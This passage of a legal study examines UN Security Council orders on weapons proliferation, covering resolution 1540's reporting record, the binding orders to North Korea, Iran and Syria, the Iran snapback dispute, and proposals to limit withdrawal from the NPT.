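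Practice has probably settled the legal question in the Council's favour, much as it settled the effect of an abstention. Governments that denied the Council's power to legislate have since passed the required laws and submitted the required reports, and no court has ruled against either resolution. India found a way to comply while keeping its objection. Later in 2004 it had the General Assembly take note of resolution 1540, and its Permanent Mission to the UN argued that the Assembly's representative character "validates and reinforces" member states' commitments.

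That practice covers a narrow field. Hou (2023) counts resolutions on counter-terrorism, non-proliferation and migrant smuggling as Council legislation, but the smuggling resolutions are poor examples of general rules because they authorised action off Libya for limited periods. The clearest later case is resolution 2178 of 2014, which obliges all states to punish people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. Like the two earlier resolutions, it deals with private individuals whom almost no government will defend. The Council has not issued a permanent general order limiting states' own weapons or military research.

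### Reports and laws since 2004

Resolution 1540 set a deadline of 28 October 2004 for first reports. Many governments missed it, but by the committee's count nearly all of them reported at least once over the following eighteen years.

| Date of count | UN members that had reported | UN members that had not |
|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 129 | 62 |
| July 2008 | 155 | 37 |
| April 2011 | 168 | 24 |
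| 2016 | 176 | 17 |
| 2022 | 185 | 8 |

A state moves into the middle column by sending a single report, even if it is a short letter sent twenty years ago. Most of the late reporters were small or poor states with few officials to spare and no weapons industry, so their delay was a poor guide to the risk they posed. Of the eight non-reporters, North Korea was the one whose exports had most worried other governments.

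The committee also keeps a matrix for each state, a form with a line for each duty in paragraphs 1 to 3 and separate columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The committee's experts fill in the laws and other measures they can find. By 2011 they had found laws prohibiting the proliferation of these weapons in 140 states, up from 65 in 2006. Part of that increase is real, but part comes from better records, because in 2006 the experts had worked mainly from the 129 reports and later used public sources to cover every member.

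The 2022 comprehensive review found further progress since the 2016 review, with the same weak areas. States have done most to prohibit chemical and nuclear weapons, where treaties already required many of them to legislate, and less to secure biological materials and control means of delivery. It is therefore hard to say how much the resolution itself achieved, since parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had to outlaw private chemical weapons anyway.

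The matrix has a column for enforcement, but it records only whether the law provides penalties, not whether the police have investigated anyone, customs officers can recognise a controlled valve, or laboratories lock their freezers. A state with a model statute and no border guards therefore scores better than one with careful officials and an old law. The absence of nuclear or biological attacks by terrorists does not prove that the controls work, because such attacks were rare before 2004. The controls clearly failed with chemical weapons. UN-backed investigators found that the Islamic State group used sulphur mustard in Syria in 2015 and 2016, when it held territory that no government could police.

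The duties continue without renewal, but the committee needs a new mandate each time its term ends. The Council extended the mandate for two years in 2006, three in 2008 and ten in 2011, then twice for short periods while the review was delayed. On 30 November 2022 the Council adopted resolution 2663, which extends the mandate to 30 November 2032. The vote was unanimous, although Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months earlier had left the permanent members unable to agree on much else.

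For states outside the NPT, the more telling evidence is their legislation. Pakistan passed an export control act covering nuclear and biological goods and missiles in September 2004, five months after the vote. India passed an act in 2005 that prohibits private persons from making or transferring weapons of mass destruction. Both laws meet the requirements of paragraphs 2 and 3, but the resolution was not their only cause. Pakistan was under American pressure after the Khan affair, and India was about to agree its nuclear deal with Washington, for which good export controls were one of the conditions. The preamble to India's act also describes the country as a nuclear-weapon state, a status the Council had told India in 1998 that it could not have.

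## Council orders to North Korea, Iran and Syria, 2006–2025

Resolution 1540 did not restrict governments' own weapons programmes. To make a government give up its programme, the Security Council uses targeted resolutions, which place obligations on a named state. It did this to Iraq in 1991 and sent inspectors, who worked there until 1998. From 2006 it gave comparable orders to three states in different legal positions. North Korea had left the NPT, Iran was still a party to it but refused to stop enriching uranium, and Syria was about to join the Chemical Weapons Convention.

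### North Korea: the treaty's duties without the treaty

After North Korea tested missiles in July 2006, the Council demanded in resolution 1695 that it suspend its missile programme, but did not cite Chapter VII. According to Mutalov, Russia and China insisted on the omission because they feared that the United States would use a Chapter VII text to justify acting alone. On 9 October North Korea announced its first nuclear test. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718, this time finding "a clear threat to international peace and security" and acting under Chapter VII (United Nations, *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2006).

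The Council "demands" that North Korea conduct no more tests, retract its announcement of withdrawal from the NPT, and return to the treaty and to IAEA safeguards. It then "decides" that North Korea "shall abandon all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes" and "shall act strictly in accordance with" the duties of NPT parties and the terms of its old safeguards agreement. It also orders North Korea to give inspectors whatever further access to people, documents and sites they consider necessary.

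The Council had good reason to order North Korea to act by the NPT's terms instead of only ordering it to rejoin. Joining a treaty is an act of consent that the Council cannot perform for a state, so under an order only to rejoin, the NPT's duties would not have applied until North Korea obeyed. The order to act by the treaty's terms applied at once. Paulus and Müller (2006), in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, describe the result as an "NPT-like" regime that rests on the Charter alone. This also made the old argument over whether North Korea had validly left the NPT much less important, because the order covers North Korea whichever side is right.

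The Council's order is harder for North Korea to escape than the treaty because the order has no withdrawal clause. As with resolution 1373, only a new Council decision can end North Korea's duties under it.

Paulus and Müller consider two objections. The first is that forcing a state to join a treaty violates sovereign equality. They answer that North Korea freely accepted the Charter, including the Council's power to bind it, and that Article 2(7) allows enforcement measures even in domestic affairs. The second, raised by some lawyers, is that Chapter VII covers temporary measures during a crisis, while lasting settlements belong under Chapter VI, where the Council can only recommend. This objection is stronger, because permanent disarmament looks more like a settlement than a temporary measure. But the Charter sets no time limit on measures under Article 41, and the Council had already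 imposed similar duties on Iraq with little protest from other governments.

North Korea's ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, "totally rejected" the resolution, called it "gangster-like" and complained that the Council ignored American threats. In the UN summary of his speech, he did not claim that leaving the NPT had put his country beyond the Council's authority. After he walked out, the American ambassador, John Bolton, suggested that the Council should consider North Korea's adherence to the Charter's chapter on membership, which allows the UN to expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles. Expulsion would have been self-defeating, because North Korea's duty to obey the Council comes from its membership.

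In later resolutions the Council left the core order largely unchanged but strengthened the ban on testing. Its 2006 ban on nuclear tests used the word "demands", which some governments do not accept as binding. In resolution 2094 of 2013, the Council "decides" that North Korea shall conduct no further nuclear tests or launches using ballistic missile technology. The NPT contains no ban on launches, and Mutalov notes that no treaty or custom forbids a state to test missiles, so the Council was the only source of that duty.

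In 2006 the sanctions on North Korea covered heavy weapons, goods for the weapons programmes, luxury goods and the assets of designated people. By the end of 2017 they had expanded to cover most of the country's legal export trade.

| Resolution | What North Korea had done | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 (2009) | Second nuclear test | Ban on nearly all arms exports; a panel of experts to investigate violations |
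| 2094 (2013) | Third nuclear test | Ban on financial services that could help the weapons programmes |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test | Duty on all states to inspect cargo going to or from North Korea through their territory |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Ceiling on coal exports; ban on exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Two launches of intercontinental missiles | Ban on exports of coal, iron and iron ore; no increase in workers sent abroad |
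| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; first ceiling on supplies of refined oil |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Another intercontinental missile launch | Ceiling on refined oil cut to 500,000 barrels a year; workers abroad to go home by the end of 2019 |

The Council was more cautious about interception at sea. In 2006 it only "called upon" states to cooperate in inspecting cargo, and China voted for the resolution but told the Council it did not approve of such inspections. In 2009 the Council called upon states to inspect suspect ships on the high seas, but only with the consent of the state where they were registered. A state that refused had to direct the ship to a port for inspection. A ship's owner could still gain time by registering it in a state that would neither consent nor direct it to port.

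North Korea has obeyed none of the main orders. It carried out five of its six nuclear tests after the Council told it to stop. IAEA inspectors returned to its Yongbyon site in 2007 under a diplomatic agreement, but North Korea expelled them in April 2009 and they have not worked there since. SIPRI estimated that in January 2025 North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. Mutalov reports that North Korea tested 90 missiles in 2022 alone.

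The sanctions reduced North Korea's income. Coal brought in about $1.2 billion in 2016, about 40 per cent of export revenue, before the Council banned the trade. But China and Russia, which both border North Korea, enforced the rules loosely. Mutalov cites a 2019 estimate that oil deliveries had reached seven times the permitted amount, mostly from those two countries. The North Korean case is therefore better evidence of what happens when a target's neighbours do not want it to collapse than of what sanctions on this scale could achieve if all states applied them.

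### Iran: an order to stop what the treaty allows

Iran joined the NPT at the start and never left. In 2002 an exiled opposition group alleged that it was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. IAEA inspectors then found traces of enriched uranium at sites where Iran had declared none. Iran said the traces had come with imported equipment, and they matched samples that Pakistan later supplied from its own laboratory. The match supported part of Iran's account but did not excuse Iran, whose safeguards agreement required it to report nuclear material and the plants that used it.

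The remedy was disputed because the NPT does not ban enrichment. Article IV recognises the parties' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and several states without weapons enrich uranium under inspection. Iran voluntarily suspended enrichment during negotiations, under agreements made in 2003 and 2004 with Britain, France and Germany (the E3). The E3 made their full offer in August 2005. According to Mutalov, its incentives were vague and it amounted to a ban on producing nuclear fuel. Iran rejected it and restarted a plant that converts uranium for enrichment. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance that September and reported the case to the Council in February 2006.

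The Council turned the voluntary suspension into a duty. Resolution 1696, adopted in July 2006, "demands" that Iran suspend all work on enrichment and on reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. It cites Article 40 of the Charter, which covers provisional measures to stop a situation from getting worse. Iran did not comply, and in December the Council adopted resolution 1737, which "decides" that Iran "shall" suspend this work and its heavy-water projects. Those projects could lead to a reactor well suited to making plutonium. The resolution also imposed sanctions under Article 41. Resolution 1929, adopted in June 2010, widened the arms embargo and prohibited work on missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons.

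An IAEA report reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists the nuclear requirements these resolutions place on Iran. Iran must suspend enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work, and give inspectors the access they need to verify this. It must also comply "fully and without qualification" with its safeguards agreement, including modified Code 3.1. Under that rule, a state tells the agency about a new plant when it decides to build it, rather than shortly before it brings in nuclear material. Iran accepted the rule in 2003 but later claimed that it could suspend its acceptance. While the Council's order was in force, Iran had to follow the rule whether or not that claim was valid.

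The Council only "called upon" Iran to ratify its Additional Protocol, an agreement giving inspectors wider access, and to follow its terms in the meantime. As with North Korea and the NPT, the Council did not use its binding verb to make a state join an agreement.

### Did the Council exceed its powers?

From 2006 onwards, Iran told the Council that these orders were unlawful. It argued first that its programme did not threaten the peace. Inspectors had not found that it had diverted declared nuclear material to weapons, and the Council had expressed concern about "proliferation risks" without expressly finding a threat to the peace. Second, members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", and Iran argued that a decision removing a treaty right did not meet that condition. Iran added that it had suspended enrichment voluntarily, to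 build confidence, and that this voluntary step could not become a legal duty.

The first point is a fair criticism of the drafting, since the Council stated the threat explicitly in the North Korean resolution and could have done the same for Iran. But the Council can use Articles 40 and 41 only after a finding under Article 39, so it implied one by citing them. The Council also does not have to wait for inspectors to prove that a state is building a bomb, and Iran had given it reasonable grounds for concern by hiding enrichment work for years.

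Article 25 may limit which decisions members must accept, as Iran argued, or it may describe how they must carry them out. The International Court of Justice's 1971 Namibia opinion gives Iran's reading some support. Before calling the Council's decisions binding, the Court checked that they conformed to the Charter's purposes and principles, which suggests that a decision outside them would not bind. Iran still had to show that a temporary halt to enrichment fell outside those purposes, and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is hard to separate from keeping the peace. Its treaty right does not settle the matter, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties, as Libya discovered in 1992. The argument that Iran had suspended enrichment voluntarily fails because the duty came from the Council's decision, and the earlier suspension only supplied its content.

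The Council has a stronger case against Iran than against North Korea in one respect. It ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons program, but it ordered Iran only to suspend its sensitive nuclear work, and it offered to suspend sanctions if Iran complied. Lawyers who believe that Chapter VII allows only temporary measures therefore have less to object to in Iran's case.

Iran did not suspend enrichment. Its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, grew from a few hundred when the Council took up the case to about 19,000 when the negotiations succeeded in 2015.

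### The 2015 deal and its reversed veto

In July 2015 Iran, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, the United States and the European Union agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA. It was a political agreement, not a treaty. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors, and keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms.

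Six days later the Council adopted resolution 2231. It "endorses" the deal and "urges" the parties to carry it out, but does not order Iran to observe the limits. The earlier resolutions ended in January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. The Council also softened its language on missiles from an order to a call. In effect, it dropped obligations that Iran had disobeyed for nine years in return for promises that Iran was ready to keep. Inspectors reported that Iran kept within the main limits until 2019, the year after the United States left the deal.

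The negotiators knew that a future attempt to restore sanctions might meet a Russian or Chinese veto. They avoided this by making the Council vote on the opposite question. The procedure, known as snapback, appears in paragraphs 11 and 12 of resolution 2231 and has four steps:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" by another.
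2. The Council must vote within thirty days on a draft resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions.
3. If no member has submitted such a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. Unless the Council adopts the draft, the six old resolutions apply again when the thirty days end.

Britain, France or the United States could therefore each bring sanctions back by casting a veto, and Russia and China could not prevent this by voting. The procedure was available only until 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, when resolution 2231 was to end unless the old resolutions had returned by then.

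The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. Paragraph 10 of the resolution still named it as a participant in the nuclear deal, but it had left the deal two years earlier, and most Council members, including Britain and France, held that it no longer qualified. The Council's president took no action on the US notice.

The E3 gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the deadline. On 19 September the Council rejected a draft resolution that would have continued sanctions relief, with nine members voting against. According to the E3, the old resolutions came back into force on 28 September.

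China, Iran and Russia reject that account. In a letter of 20 October, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces, they argued that the E3 had stopped meeting their own commitments and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure, and therefore had no right to invoke snapback. They added that every provision of resolution 2231 had ended on 18 October. The E3 replied a month later that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had acknowledged this. They had also offered in July 2025 to extend the deadline, but Iran had not accepted.

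The text supports the E3's position. Under paragraph 11, the procedure begins when a participant notifies the Council of what it believes, much as the NPT's exit clause depends on what the withdrawing state decides. Paragraph 9 also counters the claim about 18 October, because it cancels the scheduled ending if the old resolutions have already returned.

The objection about standing is stronger. Under a principle in the Namibia opinion, a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. The E3 had used similar reasoning against the United States in 2020, and in 2023 they kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift. But they had never left the deal, and their default was smaller than Iran's and came after Iran had exceeded the deal's main limits.

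No court has ruled on the dispute. The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, acted on the E3's view by telling all members that the sanctions were back. The IAEA's Board also acted on that view in November, when it asked the agency to report again on Iran's compliance with the six resolutions. Iran wrote to the agency in February 2026 that it regarded any measure based on snapback as "null and void".

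### What inspectors can see in Iran

The Council's orders to Iran came back into force when inspectors were least able to check compliance. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's Board adopted its request for reports.

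The agency's last full estimate of the stockpile dates from the day the attacks began. Iran then had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than thirty times the limit in the 2015 deal. Of this, 440.9 kilograms had reached 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. That would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, by the agency's usual yardstick of about 42 kilograms per bomb.

By the end of February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once since the attacks, except a power plant in early construction that contained no nuclear material. It had not let them into any of the damaged facilities, which included all its declared enrichment plants. The IAEA said in a report reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies that it could not give the size or location of the stockpile or confirm that enrichment had stopped. Commercial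 satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched material.

Iran told the agency that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspection "legally untenable". Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, answered that Iran could not make its duties under the safeguards agreement depend on the removal of threats. He was right that the agreement contains no such condition. But a government that has just lost inspected sites to bombing has a reason to hide what remains, and a Council order does not remove it. Iranian politicians have also debated leaving the NPT. On the E3's reading, withdrawal would not free Iran from the order to suspend enrichment, because the order rests on the Charter.

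### Syria: an order to a state about to join

Syria had refused for years to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans these weapons and requires parties to destroy them. On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States prepared to strike Syria without the Council's authority. On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether anything could prevent the strike, and he replied that President Bashar al-Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea the same day.

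American and Russian negotiators announced a plan on 14 September after a few days of talks. Hayashi (2018), in *Benefits of a Legally Non-Binding Agreement*, argues that the plan benefited from not being legally binding. The two countries could conclude it quickly, and because it created no legal obligations, the rule against binding third parties did not apply. The plan left the legal work to Syria, the convention's agency and the Council.

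Syria deposited its accession on the day of the announcement. The convention would come into force for Syria thirty days later, on 14 October. Syria promised to apply it provisionally until then, taking on its duties before being formally bound by them. The convention does not mention provisional application, so the promise depended on the other parties accepting it, and none objected.

On 27 September the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's agency, required Syria to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate all its chemical weapons in the first half of 2014. Inspectors could go to any site in the country. The convention lets the agency set the schedule for a state that joins late, so the deadlines stayed within the treaty.

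Hours later the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013). In it the Council "decides" that Syria shall not use, make, keep or transfer chemical weapons, and that it "shall comply with all aspects" of the agency's decision. The agency had not yet set some of the intermediate deadlines, so the Council was in effect ordering Syria to meet dates that another body would choose later.

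The Council's order added to the consent Syria had already given. It applied immediately, before the convention was formally in force for Syria, and would have continued to apply if Syria had withdrawn from the convention, which parties may do on ninety days' notice. It gave inspectors the right to interview any individual they thought important. It also authorised other states to take possession of the weapons and remove them for destruction, which would otherwise have been difficult because the convention forbids its parties to acquire or transfer chemical weapons.

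### Whether resolution 2118 was binding

The Council did not say that it was acting under Chapter VII. In the meeting record, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2013), the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that the resolution did not fall under that chapter and permitted no automatic enforcement. Kerry, speaking next, called the resolution legally binding.

Resolution 2118 on Syria could be binding even though it does not cite Chapter VII. Bellinger (2013), a former legal adviser to the US State Department, lists in *The Security Council Resolution on Syria* three elements that government lawyers like to see in a binding resolution: a finding of a threat to the peace, the words "acting under Chapter VII", and the verb "decides". He regards including them as good practice, not a legal requirement. Resolution 2118 has the finding and the verb, but it recalls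 members' duties under Article 25 instead of using the Chapter VII phrase. The research organisation Security Council Report, in *In Hindsight* (2013), likewise concludes from the Namibia opinion that the Council need not cite Chapter VII.

Bellinger explains that after the wars in Iraq and Libya, Russia and China wanted the phrase left out because Washington might use it to justify force. The omission weakened the threat behind the order but not the order itself. It might have let Syria argue under Article 2(7) that the matter was within its domestic jurisdiction, but Syria had already accepted a treaty on the subject.

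### Consent under threat

Syria joined before the Council ordered it to do anything, so the order cannot explain why it joined. The American threat explains much more. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, reminded the Council that Syria had until recently denied having chemical weapons. Within days of Kerry's remark, Syria admitted having them and joined the convention, after refusing to join for decades.

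The threat of attack was credible but not certain to be carried out. The British parliament had voted against taking part on 29 August, and President Barack Obama was struggling to win support in Congress. Russia, which supported Assad's government, offered it a deal that left him in power. Syria could spare the chemical weapons it gave up, and its conventional forces fought on. It would probably not have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention without the threat, but the threat might have failed without Russia's offer.

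Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained by unlawful threats of force. The United States had no authority from the Council and was not defending itself against an attack, so many lawyers thought its threat against Syria unlawful. On that view, Syria could have argued that its accession was void, but it never did, and it presented the decision as its own. Even if the accession had been void, the resolution's orders would still have bound Syria, because they rest on its membership of the UN.

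### Syrian stocks destroyed, and later attacks

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of them left the country on 23 June 2014, a week before the deadline, though Syria had missed several earlier dates. American specialists neutralised much of the most dangerous material aboard a ship in the Mediterranean. In January 2016 the OPCW announced that the whole declared stockpile had been destroyed. Neither North Korea nor Iran has given up anything comparable under a Council order.

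The declaration was incomplete, and the attacks did not stop. Joint UN-OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so disarmament could not remove it, but Syria should have had no sarin left. The OPCW's own investigators later found the government responsible for further attacks, including one at Douma that killed 43 people in April 2018. In 2021 the convention's parties suspended Syria's right to vote.

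After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government promised to cooperate and let inspectors return. In 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the old programme, in addition to the 26 or so that Syria had declared. Syria's OPCW membership and the Council's binding order gave inspectors the right to visit any place in the country, but under Assad they could ask to see only the places they knew about, and the government controlled the roads to them.

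### When the permanent members stop agreeing

In resolution 2118 the Council had decided to "impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria failed to comply. In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on that basis. Russia and China vetoed them, and later that year Russia also vetoed the renewal of the joint investigating team. In resolution 2397 the Council had similarly promised to restrict North Korea's oil supplies further if it launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched such missiles in 2022, and that May Russia and China vetoed the new restrictions. Mutalov notes that these were their first vetoes on North Korea.

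A permanent member that votes for future measures can therefore still veto them later. Snapback avoided this problem because the measures returned unless the Council acted, but it did not ensure that states would apply them. China is the main buyer of Iranian oil, and neither it nor Russia accepts that the sanctions are in force. The committee that supervises the sanctions works by consensus, so either government can block its decisions.

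Monitoring is more vulnerable than the orders. The duties the Council imposed on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of eight experts it created in 2009 to investigate violations needed a new mandate every year. The sanctions prohibit North Korea from exporting arms, and the panel had reported on shipments to Russia, which was using the arms in its war against Ukraine. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April.

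Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to expire unless the Council renewed them, but it could not get this because the United States, Britain and France can each veto any change. Every UN member must still apply the sanctions, and the Council's sanctions committee still exists, but it lost its investigators when a veto ended the panel.

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do the panel's work outside the UN. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team, which can publish without Russian or Chinese agreement, released its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and a second in October, on North Korea's cyber theft and its computer workers abroad.

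The team cannot do everything the panel did. The Council had urged all states to give the panel information, and the panel, as a UN body, could recommend names to the sanctions committee. The panel also included Russian and Chinese experts, whose agreement made its findings harder to dismiss. Mutalov argues that such coalitions struggle for legitimacy because a few like-minded governments design them and rely on their own intelligence. This weakens the team when it needs help from ports and banks in countries outside the coalition.

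But unlike earlier coalitions, the monitoring team has the advantage of checking compliance with orders that the Council has already made binding on every member, including Russia. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop weapons shipments, followed an incident in which a navy boarded a North Korean ship carrying missiles to Yemen and had to release it because no law allowed anyone to seize the cargo. In June 2024 Russia signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea, and later that year North Korea sent Russia more than 10,000 troops. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Russia's sanctions obligations take precedence over that treaty, but Russia can veto any attempt by the Council to enforce them.

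## Proposals to restrict withdrawal, and Iran's threat to leave, 2004–2026

After North Korea left the NPT in 2003, the Security Council did not order it to do anything until 2006, and the other parties did not agree on a penalty. From 2004, governments, expert panels and former negotiators proposed ways to make leaving harder, or at least less useful to a state that wanted weapons. The Council took up a few of these ideas in 2009, but only as recommendations. Iran has been debating withdrawal since the attacks of 2025 and 2026, and its case shows how much the proposals would have achieved.

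### The argument that withdrawal is conditional

George Bunn, who had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, and John Rhinelander, a former deputy legal adviser at the US State Department, made the legal case for Security Council action on withdrawals in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (2005). When the NPT's drafters adapted the withdrawal clause of the 1963 test ban treaty, they added requirements that a withdrawing state notify the Council and give its reasons. Bunn and Rhinelander argued that these additions would have been pointless unless the drafters wanted the Council to act on the information. In their view, the parties in effect asked the Council to police withdrawals that threaten the peace.

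In *NPT Withdrawal*, a companion article, Bunn and Rhinelander add that every party consented to such action when it accepted the clause. Like Bunn and Timerbaev, they think the Council could delay a withdrawal, forbid it or attach conditions, and they argue that it could still act after the three months had run out. They also argue that in 1993 the Council could have ordered North Korea to return to compliance, stop hiding evidence, give up equipment with a clear weapons use, and stay in the treaty until the dispute was over.

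The claim about consent goes further than the text of Article X, but Bunn and Rhinelander do not need it, since UN members consented to Council orders when they joined the UN. The clause adds a formal occasion for the Council to meet and consider the state's reasons.

Lawyers on both sides quote Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations. He wrote that the existence of extraordinary events is "left completely to the decision of the withdrawing party", but he also thought that the Council might treat a withdrawal as a threat to the peace and impose sanctions. The two views are compatible if the state judges its own reasons for leaving and the Council judges the danger. Shaker also expected the Council to address the security worries of the state that wanted to leave, a role that most later proposals ignored.

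### What a departing state would owe

Several proposals kept the right to withdraw but restricted what a departing state could do with the material and technology it had gained as a party. At a preparatory meeting for the 2005 review conference, France argued that the Council could forbid such a state to use nuclear material, plants or technology acquired from others, and that the state should return them to the suppliers. Germany wanted all equipment, technology and know-how gained through membership to stay under IAEA safeguards permanently.

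A group of experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities proposed a broader rule, under which everything nuclear that a state possessed on the day it left would remain under safeguards, regardless of who had built it. A panel of former ministers and presidents advising the UN secretary-general proposed that a notice of withdrawal should lead to immediate inspections, which the Council could order if necessary.

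Germany also made the most restrictive proposal, that a state could not withdraw while it "is or is alleged to be" in breach of the treaty. The word "alleged" would have let any government block a withdrawal by making an accusation, because the proposal did not say who would decide whether the accusation was true.

The table applies these ideas to North Korea in 2003 and to Iran if it left now.

| Proposal | North Korea in 2003 | Iran in 2026 |
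|---|---|---|
| Return what foreign suppliers provided | Little to return: it had copied its main reactor from a published British design and probably mined its own uranium | Covers the Russian-built power reactor at Bushehr; the first centrifuge designs came through smugglers, so no lawful supplier could take them back |
| Keep everything the state holds under safeguards | Covers its reactor, its plutonium plant and its plutonium | Covers its enrichment plants and its enriched uranium, if inspectors can find it |
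| Inspect as soon as the state gives notice | North Korea had already expelled the inspectors | Inspectors have no access to the bombed sites |
| Bar withdrawal by a state in breach | Would have kept North Korea in the treaty on paper | Would bar Iran, which the IAEA's Board found in breach in June 2025 |

A requirement to return supplied goods has the simplest legal basis, because the seller can write it into the contract and the buyer accepts it. But a state that makes its own equipment has little to return. The Stanford and Princeton rule would cover both countries fully, but only a Council order would bind a state that had never agreed to the rule.

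### A resolution adopted in advance

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, proposed that the Council adopt a general resolution under Chapter VII before the next crisis. It would apply to any state that gave notice of withdrawal after the IAEA had found it in non-compliance. The resolution would declare such a withdrawal a threat to the peace and require that material and equipment the state had obtained while under safeguards stay under inspection or leave the country.

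Goldschmidt's reasoning was political as much as legal. In 1993 and 2003 China had to decide whether to support an order against a neighbour it wanted to protect. A general resolution would let governments vote on a rule without condemning a friend, and a later finding by the IAEA would trigger the rule. He also proposed a companion resolution for violators that stay in the treaty. It would give inspectors wider access than an ordinary safeguards agreement allows, until the IAEA was satisfied.

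Bunn and Rhinelander suggested a milder step, in which the Council would announce that it would examine every withdrawal to see whether the state was leaving to make weapons. They cited the 1992 presidential statement on proliferation and resolution 1540 as precedents. Resolution 1540 is a weak precedent for Goldschmidt's version because it restricts private actors, whereas his rule would restrict governments and settle the Article 39 question in advance. Happold's objection to Council legislation would apply more strongly to his rule than to resolution 1540.

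The politics were also harder than the plan assumed. By 2005 Iran was widely seen as the state most likely to leave, so a vote on the general rule would have been partly a vote on Iran. But adopting the resolution before June 2025 would have helped considerably. A withdrawal notice from Iran today would then put the order into effect without a vote that Russia or China could block, although inspectors would still need Iran to let them in.

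### The objection that the parties kept the right

Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, set out the opposing view in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (2012). He relies on the words of Article X that leave the judgement to the departing state. In his view, the only limit is good faith, meaning that the state must be sincere and must not use its reasons as a pretext. Other governments and the Council may criticise the reasons but not overrule them.

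Joyner treats the notice requirements as duties, not as conditions for withdrawal. A state that gave late or incomplete notice would be responsible for that breach, but it would still have left. He relies on the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada, who compares Article X with Article 51 of the Charter, which requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Council. Many fail to do so, and nobody concludes from that alone that their self-defence was unlawful. The comparison fits the three months' notice less well, because that notice is meant to give other states time to respond before the withdrawal takes effect.

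Joyner also cites US practice. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President Bush said that the world had changed since 1972 and that the treaty prevented the country from developing defences. He named no specific event, and no government claimed that the withdrawal was legally invalid. In 2007 the United States told the NPT's parties that the treaty "conveys no power to stop withdrawal", even if other states think the reasons for it are frivolous.

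Many non-aligned governments, including Iran's, also object that new limits on withdrawal would add to the burdens of states without nuclear weapons while the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. The parties could change Article X only by amendment. Article VIII requires a majority of all parties to approve an amendment, including the five nuclear powers and every party with a seat on the IAEA's Board. The amendment would then bind only the states that ratified it, so a government could keep the old right to withdraw by declining to ratify.

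This objection defeats Germany's proposed bar on withdrawal if the bar rests only on an interpretation agreed at a review conference, but it has much less force against the other proposals. France's point that a state stays responsible for earlier breaches restates Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, and a buyer that signs a contract with a return clause has consented to the clause. A Council order would rest on the Charter, so the Council would not need any power under Article X to issue it. The American statement of 2007 is consistent with this, because it was about what the NPT allows. Joyner is probably right that nobody can declare a withdrawal invalid under the treaty, but his reading of Article X does not show that a state may ignore a Chapter VII order to stay.

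### Could the Council order a state to stay?

If a state gives notice of withdrawal, the Council could find that its departure would threaten the peace and order it to stay. The Council can do this because the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, and the state would have to comply under Article 25.

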